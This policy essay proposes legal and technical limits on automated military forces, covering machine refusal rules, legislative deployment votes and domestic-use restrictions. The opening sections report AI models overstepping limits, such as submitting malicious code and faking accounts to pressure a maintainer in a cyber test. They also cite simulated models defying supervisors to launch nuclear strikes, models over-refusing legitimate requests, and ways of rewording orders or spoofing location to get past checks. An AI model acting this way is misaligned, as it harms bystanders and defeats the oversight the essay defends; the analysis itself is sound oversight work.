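The most worrying recent evidence comes from a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).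 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

In October the institute published a replay of that attack, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers made up to 16 edits to the summary from just before the attack, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program faking the internet's responses. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of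 bounds.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful, but with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where their own answers described the attack as harmful. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but this may be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested.

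A written exam on the law of armed conflict would therefore show little about what a machine does halfway through a mission. Testers have to give it an unlawful order during a long task and see whether it obeys. The experiment also supports having a separate reviewer, because the same model was a better judge of the attack when it wasn't carrying it out. The reviewer should see the evidence and the planned actions as well as the first model's explanation. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who used such assistants would also have one. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that reasoning like this can mislead a monitor.

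These models, though, had a legitimate task and chose a forbidden way to do it, so the results apply more directly to machines that exceed their orders than to machines that obey unlawful ones. The results also suggest that a plotter could trick the machines by telling them that the operation is an exercise.

A closer test of obedience is *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), which gave models instructions meant to be illegal under American or Chinese law, though they were not military orders. Two people checked a random sample of 600 and confirmed that the instruction was unlawful in 98% of the American cases but only 91% of the Chinese ones. If people agree on the right answers no more often than that, nobody can show that a machine catches 99% of unlawful orders.

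Models also refuse when they shouldn't. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help get around rules that didn't deserve obedience, for instance because they were absurd or came from an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule might not deserve obedience, but they usually still declined to help. An army of such machines might respect a usurper's curfew as readily as a lawful one, and refuse to help a legislator through a cordon to vote against the curfew.

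### A thousand false refusals

Even if the machines judged orders very accurately, most of the orders they refused would be lawful, because unlawful orders are so rare. Suppose ten orders in a million are unlawful, and the machines refuse 99% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million orders, they would correctly refuse about ten and wrongly refuse about 1,000. Since about 99 in every 100 refusals would be mistakes, commanders would soon get into the habit of overriding refusals, including the ten correct ones.

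The table compares this with two other arrangements. In one, a second reviewer checks each refusal and upholds 99% of correct refusals and 1% of false ones. In the other, the machines check only orders that resemble an act on a short list of flagrant acts. The example assumes 1,000 such orders, including five of the ten unlawful orders.

| Arrangement | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
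|---|---|---|---|
| Check every order | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Check every order, then review each refusal | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Check only orders close to the short list | 5 | 1 | 83% |

The second arrangement looks best, but it assumes the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the first system. The short list misses half the unlawful orders, but commanders would have good reason to take each refusal seriously.

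To be 95% confident that a system wrongly refuses fewer than one lawful order in 100,000, testers would have to give it about 300,000 lawful orders without a false refusal. To be equally confident that it refuses more than 99% of unlawful orders, they would have to give it about 300 unlawful orders and see it refuse them all. These results would apply only to orders like the ones tested, and a plotter can keep rewording an unlawful order until the system accepts it. If each version independently had a 1% chance of being accepted, a plotter who tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of success. The machines should therefore report every refusal to someone outside the chain of command and stop considering new versions after a few attempts.

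### Objections, and the case for a short list

A short list of acts that the machines always refuse might include:

- detaining legislators or senior judges, or keeping them out of their buildings, without the consent of the body they belong to
- stopping an election or seizing the ballots
- killing people who have surrendered
- deleting the command record or bypassing it

The list resembles the rule for human soldiers, whose duty to refuse is clearest when an order is manifestly unlawful. The list's main advantage is that it leaves less to interpret. A machine that follows the law in general needs someone to interpret the law for it, and a president could choose a loyal lawyer to do so. Davidson suggested to Filan that machines could instead predict how Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition would keep a court that had joined a coup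 from commanding the army. But it would also let a machine overrule the court by concluding that the judges were acting in bad faith, and whoever trained the machine would have decided what good faith looks like.

Filan also worried that machines could follow the law too strictly. The US Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force, and the country began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He added that no setting is neutral, because an automated army will do something if California declares independence, and its designers will have decided what it does, perhaps without noticing. A short list doesn't remove this problem, but it leaves more of these decisions to people.

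Leaders can also lie about the facts. A machine can't easily check whether 30 people are foreign agents or whether there is a bomb in the parliament building. Some facts could come from independent sources, such as a signed report from the fire service, but a president who controls those sources can falsify their reports too. Prohibitions are safer if they apply whatever the facts are. The first rule on the list requires the legislature's consent whether or not the legislators are spies, so the machines don't have to check. The third rule is harder to apply, since a machine has to recognise a surrender, and enemy soldiers may fake one.

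An enemy could exploit a general duty to refuse unlawful orders by parking rocket launchers beside schools, or by testing a captured drone to learn which scenes make it hold fire. The law of armed conflict doesn't forbid every attack that endangers civilians, so a well-trained machine would sometimes fire anyway, but the enemy would still gain from its hesitation. An enemy would gain almost nothing from a narrower duty to refuse orders such as arresting the country's own legislature. A refusal should also cover only the order in question, so that an enemy who provokes one doesn't disable the whole force.

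The most serious objection is that a machine that judges its commanders may itself escape civilian control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but an army could not accept even a small chance of such a launch. The right to refuse should therefore be only a right not to act. The machine must openly report its refusal, and it must not sabotage the order, pursue its own plan or threaten anyone. A drone could not, for example, fire on its own side's soldiers to protect civilians, as Hugh Thompson told his helicopter crew to do at My Lai if the soldiers attacked.

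Some safeguards require machines to act, for example by blocking another command's forces if they move on the capital without authority. A failed signature check in ordinary code should trigger that action, never a model's assessment that those forces are acting unlawfully.

People also need a lawful way to overrule a mistaken refusal. For most orders, a judge could do it. For the arrest of a legislator, the legislature overrules the refusal by giving signed consent, which works badly if the president's party has a narrow majority and wants to imprison the opposition. Requiring consent from two-thirds of the members would make such arrests harder, but it would also protect a legislator who really was a spy if more than a third of the members withheld consent.

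## Giving the legislature a real vote on deployment

Machines that refuse to arrest legislators might still fight a war the legislature never approved. Deployment approval is a legislature's consent before a government sends armed forces into action. German law requires it, US law limits how long a president can fight without it, and in Britain it is only a custom. All three arrangements are based on the assumption that a government going to war sends soldiers.

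### Germany votes before the soldiers go

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's approval, normally in advance, for any deployment of armed forces. The Bundestag (2005) set out the procedure in the Parliamentary Participation Act. The government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, planned duration and cost. Members can accept or reject it but not amend it. A small mission goes ahead unless one parliamentary group or 5% of members demand a debate within seven days. In an emergency the government can act first, but it must then ask for approval without delay and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent.

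Under the Act, a deployment exists if "soldiers of the Bundeswehr are involved in armed operations", or if the government should expect them to be. The Federal Constitutional Court read this broadly in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008). In 2003, NATO sent radar aircraft, with crews about one-third German, to watch Turkish airspace around the start of the Iraq war. The aircraft were unarmed, and the government called the flights routine. The court held that the Bundestag should have voted, because the aircraft could direct fighters and missiles and NATO had already authorized attacks on hostile aircraft, leaving only Iraq's next move uncertain. Parliament has to decide before the use of force "effectively proceeds automatically", because afterwards it can't react in time. In an automated force, that moment comes when the government arms the machines and gives them permission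 to fire, which may be weeks before the first shot.

The court gave two reasons for requiring a vote: the danger to German soldiers, and the danger that a small operation grows into a war. The second also applies to machines. The court also held that doubtful cases should be resolved in parliament's favour and that a statute can't settle what the constitution means by a deployment. It could therefore extend the rule to a force without soldiers, though its test still depends on whether soldiers will be involved in fighting. In *Geltung des verfassungsrechtlichen Parlamentsvorbehalts für Duldung der US-Drohneneinsätze über die Militärbasis Ramstein* (2020), the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) reports broad agreement that using drones steered by German soldiers from Germany would need parliament's consent. Whether a swarm that nobody steers would need consent is a harder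 question.

### The American 60-day limit and the word "hostilities"

The U.S. *War Powers Resolution* (1973) requires a president who sends armed forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must end the operation within 60 days of that report unless Congress authorizes it, extends the deadline or can't meet because of an armed attack. The president may take up to 30 more days if needed to withdraw forces safely. The law also requires a report when forces enter another country "while equipped for combat", which might cover armed drones, but only hostilities, which the law doesn't define, trigger the 60-day deadline.

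That omission mattered in 2011, when the NATO air campaign in Libya passed the 60-day mark without authorization from Congress. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. The Americans mostly supplied fuel and intelligence to allies, though they also bombed air defences and fired missiles from Predator drones. No American had died. Koh relied on a 1975 executive-branch definition, under which hostilities meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units.

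In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, Koh (2011) agreed that the United States was in an armed conflict under international law, but said that "hostilities" depended particularly on the dangers facing American forces. His reading makes "hostilities" narrower than "armed conflict", whereas the House committee's 1973 report, quoted by Just Security, says the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because "hostilities" was somewhat broader.

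Koh relied on all four limits together and said that a different mix might have changed his answer. The Trump administration relied on less in 2025 when it defended its strikes on boats in the Caribbean. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said that the law applied at most to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", and that drones had kept American crews out of reach. On that reading, the law would never apply to a fully automated force. A president could use such a force to destroy another country's air force and tell Congress that hostilities had not begun.

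### What Congress's votes on Iran achieved

The Iran war of 2026 was too large for the Libya argument, so the administration instead disputed whether the 60-day clock was still running. On 1 May, the day the 60 days ran out, President Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", citing a ceasefire in force since 7 April (Axios, *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth had suggested that a ceasefire could pause or stop the clock. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine, senators replied that the American naval blockade counted as hostilities and that both sides were still using lethal force. A week later American aircraft struck an Iranian port and a coastal city, but an official said this did not restart the war (Axios, *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

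On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a House resolution directing Trump to end the war with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction under the 1973 War Powers Resolution. As a concurrent resolution, it didn't go to the president for signature. *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) contrasts it with the 2019 measure against American support for the war in Yemen, which needed Trump's signature and which he vetoed.

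A resolution that avoids the veto probably has no legal force. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal duties only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. The White House said that Congress's June vote for a war powers resolution had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). By late July the war had escalated, and the House passed a second resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one (Newsday, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). Another failed 49–50 in the Senate on 24 September (DeCamp, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

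The votes did put every member on record, and they may have made the war more costly for Trump's party. They didn't stop it.

### Britain relies on custom

British ministers can order military action without asking Parliament under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the Crown's name. In 2011 the Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own procedures, recorded a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate "before troops were committed", except in an emergency, but courts cannot enforce this convention.

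The convention still produced the clearest case of a legislature stopping an operation. In August 2013 the Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron dropped the plan. But Theresa May bombed Syria in April 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in Yemen in January 2024. The convention is weakest for unmanned weapons. In August 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had not approved military action. The strike fell outside the convention's wording because it committed no troops. Cameron told MPs about it 17 days later and called it self-defence.

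### Do fewer casualties make war easier to support?

Voters and legislators have a personal reason to object to a war when their relatives may die in it. John Mueller found in polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued from polls on Iraq that people tolerate losses if they expect to win. On either account, people have one less reason to turn against a war without casualties on their own side.

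Under conscription, legislators' own children may have to fight in the wars they vote on. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller's *No Kin in the Game* compared members of Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Having a draft-age son lowered support for conscription bills by 7 to 11 percentage points, and support returned once the son was too old to serve. Because a child's sex is close to random, this is better evidence than a comparison of hawks and doves. However, the study measured votes on the draft, which are only indirect evidence about votes on war.

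The evidence on drones is less clear. In a Gallup poll of September 2014, 60% of Americans approved of military action against Islamic State, then mainly air strikes, while 40% favoured sending ground troops. But people may dislike ground wars for other reasons, such as their length, so James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke randomly varied the kind of force in survey experiments. They found more support for drone strikes than for ground troops, but a much smaller difference between drones and piloted aircraft. Most of the political effect may therefore come from using air power instead of ground troops, rather than from removing the pilot.

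Public distrust of autonomous weapons could create opposition to deploying them, even when doing so would spare soldiers' lives. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey didn't vary how many soldiers would die, so it can't show whether people would still distrust these weapons if using them meant that none of their own soldiers would die.

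Unmanned machines can also make restraint easier. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike and said that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Overall, though, automation seems likely to make governments use force more often. The Max Planck Institute told the Bundestag that armed drones might lead to more frequent strikes because they would be available sooner than other air support.

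### A trigger that doesn't count soldiers

If soldiers no longer mark the start of a war, the law needs other signs. Each of the obvious ones has a gap.

| What triggers the vote | What it catches | How a government could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, injuries or physical damage | A strike that is over in seconds | Predict that nobody will be hurt |
| Machines in or near another country | A blockade or build-up before anyone fires | Fire long-range weapons from home |
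| The number of armed machines | A large force with a harmless-sounding mission | Use a few very powerful machines, or several small groups |
| Duration | A long campaign at low intensity | Stop, declare the operation over and start again |

The law should therefore require a vote when any one of them applies, and count operations with a common purpose together.

### Consent that the machines enforce

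Under an expiring authorization, the legislature would sign its consent with an end date, and every attack order would have to cite that consent as its legal basis. The machines would reject new attack orders after that date, even if the president and the legislature disagreed about whether the time limit had passed. A letter declaring the war "terminated" would not give the president another 60 days.

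To stop a war today, Congress has to pass a law over a probable veto, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can keep the war going. If Congress's consent expired automatically, the president would need a majority to continue the war. The 50 senators who defeated the September resolution would have had to vote for the war to keep it going. The renewal vote would need protection from the filibuster, or 41 senators could end a war that most of Congress supported.

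An enemy who knows a deployment's end date may hold out until then, and machines that stopped mid-battle would be easy targets. The machines should keep defending themselves while they withdraw, and any renewal should reach them at least two weeks before the end date so that jamming can't block it.

The legislature could also hold one share of the key that activates stored machines. This would give it a veto before the force moved, which is when the German court wanted parliament to decide. But a speaker might sign without a vote, or refuse to sign after losing one. Two officers from different parties should sign together, and the signed consent should include the hash of the recorded vote.

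Cutting off money is the older way for a legislature to stop a military operation. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for bombing Cambodia from 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day. But an automated force needs no wages and can keep fighting with weapons it has already stockpiled. If it has 30,000 missiles and fires 200 a day, it can continue for 150 days after its funding ends. If the legislature released only 6,000 missiles at a time, it would decide every 30 days whether to release more, though a country facing a large enemy might not want its reserves locked up.

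Current American proposals would weaken the legislature's control over weapons supply. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House defence bill would allow seven-year purchasing for 13 kinds of munitions, and the Senate's would allow multiyear purchasing for 19. This helps manufacturers plan, but a later Congress can't take back missiles that the army already has. Control over computing funds may let a legislature act faster if the force rents data centres by the quarter, but gives it almost no control if each machine carries all the chips it needs. Cutting maintenance funds works slowly, because machines keep running until their parts wear out.

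When voters no longer lose lives in a war, taxes could still make them bear some of its burden. In experiments in the United States and Britain, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people supported a war less when the government funded it with taxes rather than borrowing.

### One clause and three cases

A statute might read as follows, with numbers that each legislature would set for itself:

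> The government needs the legislature's prior consent to use automated forces if it should expect them to kill, injure or cause physical damage abroad; if more than 50 armed machines will be in another state or within 20 km of its border; or if armed machines will operate abroad for more than seven days. This applies whether or not the country's own soldiers are at risk. Consent must state the purpose, the area, the maximum number of machines and munitions, and an end date within 60 days. A ceasefire does not change that date. Without consent, the government may strike back at an attacker for 72 hours, using at most 500 munitions. It may shoot down incoming weapons without limit. A committee that includes the opposition may consent in secret to an operation lasting less than a day, but the government must inform the full legislature within 30 days. When consent ends, the machines must stop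 attacking and withdraw.

The existing rules would miss most of what this clause covers, at least as governments have tended to read them.

| Operation | Germany | United States | Britain | The clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 armed drones patrol just inside the border | No vote | No 60-day limit | No debate | Vote, then renewal every 60 days |
| Malware destroys 12 transformers abroad | Doubtful | Notice to committees | No debate | Secret committee vote |
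| 4,000 machines hunt insurgents abroad for three years | Doubtful | Probably no 60-day limit | Doubtful | About 18 votes |

The border patrol needs a vote because of its size and position, even though nobody expects it to fire. A government could try to avoid the vote by describing it as six separate patrols of 50, so the courts would have to decide whether the patrols had a common purpose. If someone shoots at the drones from across the border, the drones can return fire within the terms of the consent but can't pursue the attackers beyond the approved area.

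The attack on the transformers involves no machines abroad and takes perhaps two minutes, so only its physical effects trigger the clause. The committee decides in secret because a public debate would warn the target. An attack that erased a bank's records would not need consent, since it damages nothing physical. Widening the clause to cover data would require consent for such attacks, but it might also require a vote on routine espionage.

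In a long campaign, the votes may become routine. After the first year, the legislature could reasonably authorize six months at a time, provided each request included the number of people the machines had killed. Those deaths would be the main loss of life left for members to consider.

### Speed, secrecy, party loyalty and the constitution

Legislatures can act quickly when they have to. *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), from the Berlin research institute SWP, reports that the Bundestag decided urgent requests within a few days. Automated operations may be over by then. German soldiers evacuated citizens from Libya on 26 February 2011 before the Bundestag could vote, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in *On the scope of the requirement of parliamentary approval* (2015) that the government only had to report afterwards what it had done. If most operations last an afternoon,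 governments could carry out most of them without a vote under this exception. The clause therefore caps both the hours a government can operate and the munitions it can use before a vote.

Secrecy justifies letting a small committee vote in place of the full chamber, but not skipping the vote altogether. Germany already lets its government carry out rescues without parliament's prior consent if a public debate would endanger the people at risk. A small committee is easier to flatter or mislead than a full chamber, so the later disclosure matters.

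Party loyalty is harder to fix. Only five senators crossed party lines in the September vote on Iran. By 2013 the Bundestag had approved more than 70 requests to deploy forces or extend a mission, and rejected none. That record overstates the Bundestag's deference, because a government that expects to lose can change its plan or not ask. But where the governing party holds a safe majority, the vote may add little beyond a public debate. Requiring a two-thirds majority would force a government to win over some of its opponents, but it would also let a third of the members block a war that the country needed to fight.

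The separation of powers limits which of these tools a country can use. Germany's constitution already gives parliament a share in the decision. In the United States, a key share that let congressional leaders block the president's orders would probably fail under *Chadha*, for the same reason as the June resolution. An end date written into an ordinary statute is safer, because the president has signed the bill or Congress has overridden his veto. The executive branch has accepted something similar. In 1980 the Justice Department concluded that Congress may impose a 60-day limit on the use of armed forces, and Koh confirmed in 2011 that this was still its view. A president might still argue that software which rejects his orders in wartime takes away his power as commander in chief. American courts have usually declined to decide such disputes between Congress and the president, so the machines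 might keep following the statute for some time before any judge ruled on it.

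## Limiting use of the force at home

A president who wanted to stay in power unlawfully would need to use the force in the capital, where rules about foreign wars wouldn't restrain him. Most democracies have separate laws on using soldiers at home, but legislators wrote them with human soldiers in mind.

The main American law limiting use of the military at home is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. A posse comitatus is the group of residents whom a sheriff can summon to help enforce the law. The Act makes it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to willfully use "any part" of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force as a posse comitatus "or otherwise to execute the laws". It would probably cover machines, since a drone is as much a part of the Army as a soldier is, and the offender is the person who sends it.

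The Act doesn't cover police or border agents. It covers the National Guard, a part-time force that each state's governor normally commands, only when the president has called it into federal service. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and no conviction under the Act is known. When California sued over a breach in 2025, the government's lawyer argued that there was "no civil enforcement remedy", according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco judge rules Trump's use of military in LA violated federal* (2025), but the judge disagreed.

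The Act also exempts anything that the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes. The broadest authorization is the Insurrection Act of 1807. A president who "considers" that unlawful obstructions or a rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts can use the armed forces to enforce it. The president doesn't need the governor's consent or a vote in Congress, and the law sets no time limit. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) describes the law as vague and broad, but not unlimited.

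Article 87a of the German constitution lets the government use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. Soldiers can help after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. They can also help the police fight organised, armed insurgents, but only if the state or its democratic order is in danger and the police can't cope. The government must end the deployment if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, demands it. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the armed forces may use military weapons in a catastrophe, but that danger from a crowd of demonstrators doesn't count as one.

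Even this left a gap for help that the government didn't regard as a "use" of the armed forces. In 2007 German air force jets photographed protesters' camps around the G8 summit at Heiligendamm, and the government described the flights as technical assistance to the police. One jet flew over a camp at little more than 100 metres. In 2017 the Federal Administrative Court held that this flight had interfered with freedom of assembly.

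### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

In June 2025 people in Los Angeles protested against immigration raids, some of them violently. President Trump used section 12406 instead of invoking the Insurrection Act. That statute lets a president call up the National Guard against an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He called up 4,000 members of California's Guard over the governor's objection and also sent about 700 Marines.

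Judge Charles Breyer ruled the call-up illegal within days, but on 19 June the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order. It held in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) that courts can review a call-up, but only to check that the president's assessment of the facts and the law is plausible and within a "range of honest judgment".

Breyer then held a trial on what the troops had done. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) shows in detail how a ban on domestic tasks can fail. The training slides listed twelve forbidden functions, but the Defense Department gave the troops oral instructions that four of them were allowed: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. An army representative coached other agencies to write "protection" instead of "security" when they requested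 troops. More than 300 of the troops supported a drug raid at a marijuana farm over 140 miles from the city, where nobody had identified a specific threat.

The opinion also records that Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops, objected to a show of force in MacArthur Park on Father's Day because the park would be crowded. A Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty, but the operation took place three weeks later with a changed plan.

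On 2 September Breyer ruled that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act and barred them from arrests, searches, patrols, crowd control and similar tasks. The order didn't require them to leave, and the Ninth Circuit paused it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can't Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*.

In Portland, Trump called up 200 members of Oregon's Guard to protect an immigration building. A judge blocked this on 4 October, and the government responded by sending Guard members from California and calling up others from Texas. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recounts that the next day the judge barred the deployment in Oregon of federalized Guard members from any state. On 20 October a Ninth Circuit panel (2025) sided with the president under the same deferential test, but a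 larger panel of the court then took up the case.

In Chicago, a judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and the troops never reached the streets (CBS News, 2026). On 23 December the Supreme Court voted six to three to leave that order in force. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), six justices took "regular forces" to mean the professional military. Five of them added that the president probably can't call up the Guard under this clause unless the law would already let him use the professional military to enforce the law there. The Court based its ruling on the wording of the statute, not on conditions in Chicago (Just Security, *Trump v. Illinois*).

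Trump then dropped all three deployments, "for now". On 23 October 2026, more than 16 months after the first troops reached Los Angeles, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the California call-up was probably illegal. According to the governor's press release, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), the court rejected the claim of a rebellion as outside the range of honest judgment. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) welcomes the limited deference to the president but notes that the ruling had little immediate effect. The other two appeals also continued after their deployments ended. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit asked the parties in the Oregon case to propose next steps, and Illinois asked its appeals court to uphold the original order without full argument.

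The Supreme Court didn't address the Insurrection Act, which Trump threatened to invoke over protests in Minnesota in January 2026. It also left open whether a president has an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings with regular troops. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less.

The Chicago order was effective because it came before the troops were on the streets. In Los Angeles, the troops stayed while judges disagreed about how far to trust the president's account of the protests. An automated force could complete its mission before the first hearing. The limits on its use should therefore apply before any machine is deployed. They should depend on facts that software or a clerk can check, such as a place, a date or a signature, rather than on whether a protest amounts to a rebellion.

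### Limits built into the machines

| Limit | What enforces it | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| No armed machines in marked areas | Software compares the machine's position with a signed map | Whoever signs the map |
| No crowd control, arrests or surveillance | Software checks each planned act against a list | Whoever can change the list |
| Separate machines for use at home | Home machines have no weapons or weapon mounts | Whoever controls depots and purchasing |
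| A code from a court or state governor | Machines stay locked without it | The court or the governor |
| Automatic notice to the legislature | Machines don't start until the legislature's computer confirms receipt | Whoever can change the start-up check |
| Expiry after 72 hours | Each machine's internal clock | Whoever can sign a renewal |

Location limits have a precedent in American law. Section 592 of the federal criminal code bans troops from polling places unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States, and an article in Just Security's *Insurrection Act* collection argues that the ban has no emergency exception. A machine could enforce a rule like this with a map if it could reliably determine its location. A plotter who faked satellite signals could make machines in the capital behave as if they were on a training range. An enemy could also disarm machines at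 the front by making them register a location where force is banned. Checking the satellite position against camera images and the machine's record of its movements makes both kinds of deception harder.

The map's restrictions also last only as long as the authority behind them keeps them in place. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block flights near American airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss, and it did not need a regulator's approval to do so.

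People can evade a ban on specific tasks by renaming the task, as in Los Angeles. Bans would be harder to evade if they described what a bystander would see instead of the mission's purpose. A rule might forbid machines to hold a person, close a public road or form a line within 20 metres of a crowd. Those acts would then break the rule whether the mission was called "protection" or "security". Surveillance is harder to define this way, because the same camera can be used to find flood victims or protesters. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was only a contract term. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft rules on military AI are less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

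Separate hardware works as a limit however anyone describes the mission. A relief drone without a weapon mount can't shoot, though people can improvise, as when Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 by attaching explosives to a bomb-disposal robot. The larger risk is that the government transfers armed machines to an agency the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover. The Pentagon has given surplus equipment to police forces since the 1990s, and Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over protests in Minneapolis in 2020 and Los Angeles in 2025. A government could move 2,000 machines from the army to the border agency with one signature. The limits should therefore stay with each machine whoever owns it, and transfers should require the legislature's approval.

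An activation code works like a key share that covers only domestic use. The Portland case suggests that the code should come from the state where the machines will operate, since a president could otherwise bring in machines from a friendlier state. In 1957, however, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas was keeping nine Black pupils out of a Little Rock high school that a federal judge had ordered to admit them, and President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers under the Insurrection Act. If governors had held the only code, Faubus could have blocked the troops. A rule that accepted a code from either the governor or a federal court would have let them in, but it would also let a plotter who controlled either one activate the machines.

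Notice to the legislature helps opponents of a deployment reach a court sooner, though it doesn't stop the deployment by itself. When about 100 troops joined a raid in Carpinteria, some 80 miles from Los Angeles, federal officials told the local sheriff only as the raid began. A useful notice would list the number of machines, the place, the permitted tasks and the people who signed. It would go out again whenever any of these changed, since the first notice may well look harmless. But committee members will probably stop reading the notices if they receive forty a day.

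Expiry dates on domestic deployments tend to fail because officials renew the deployments. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the Los Angeles deployment by 90 days, although only 300 National Guard members remained. *Washington grapples with a National Guard deployment extended until 2029* (WTOP News, 2026) describes another deployment, which began in August 2025 as a response to a "crime emergency". Under a 30-day limit, continuing it until the start of 2029 would take 41 renewals, which would restrain a president only if someone else had to approve them.

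### A flood, and a crowd on day four

Exceptions for disaster relief are easy to widen because few politicians want to vote against rescue efforts. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress amended the Insurrection Act in 2006 so that presidents could use troops to restore order after a natural disaster or an epidemic. All 50 governors objected, and Congress repealed the change in 2008.

In a hypothetical state, a river floods a city. The governor releases a code that allows 300 unarmed machines to rescue people and to carry and protect supplies for seven days within a mapped flood area. On the fourth morning, 2,000 people gather on dry ground outside city hall to protest about slow aid. At 09:00, the defence ministry orders 60 machines to the square to "protect relief supplies".

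| Limit | What happens at 09:00 |
|---|---|
| Permitted missions | The order passes, because protecting supplies is on the list |
| Governor's code | Still valid for all 300 machines |
| Expiry | Three days left |
| Location | The machines reject the order, because the square is 800 metres outside the flood area |
| Notice | The governor, a legislative committee and the duty judge receive the order and the rejection |

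The ministry's obvious next step is to ask the water authority to extend the flood area to include the square. The authority updates the map every day as the river moves, and its director may not know why the ministry wants this change. If the director signs the new map at 10:00, the machines set off. They stop at the edge of the square because their next move would put them in a line within 20 metres of the crowd. The protesters can see 60 parked machines, but only the people who receive the notices know what the ministry ordered.

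By noon the judge could hold a hearing by video. Revoking the governor's code would be the simplest remedy, but it would halt the rescue of people still on their roofs. A narrower order, signed with the court's own key, could send the 60 machines back to the flooded streets and leave the other 240 working. It could also restore the old map and require the ministry to preserve the command record. The machines would obey as soon as they had checked the signature.

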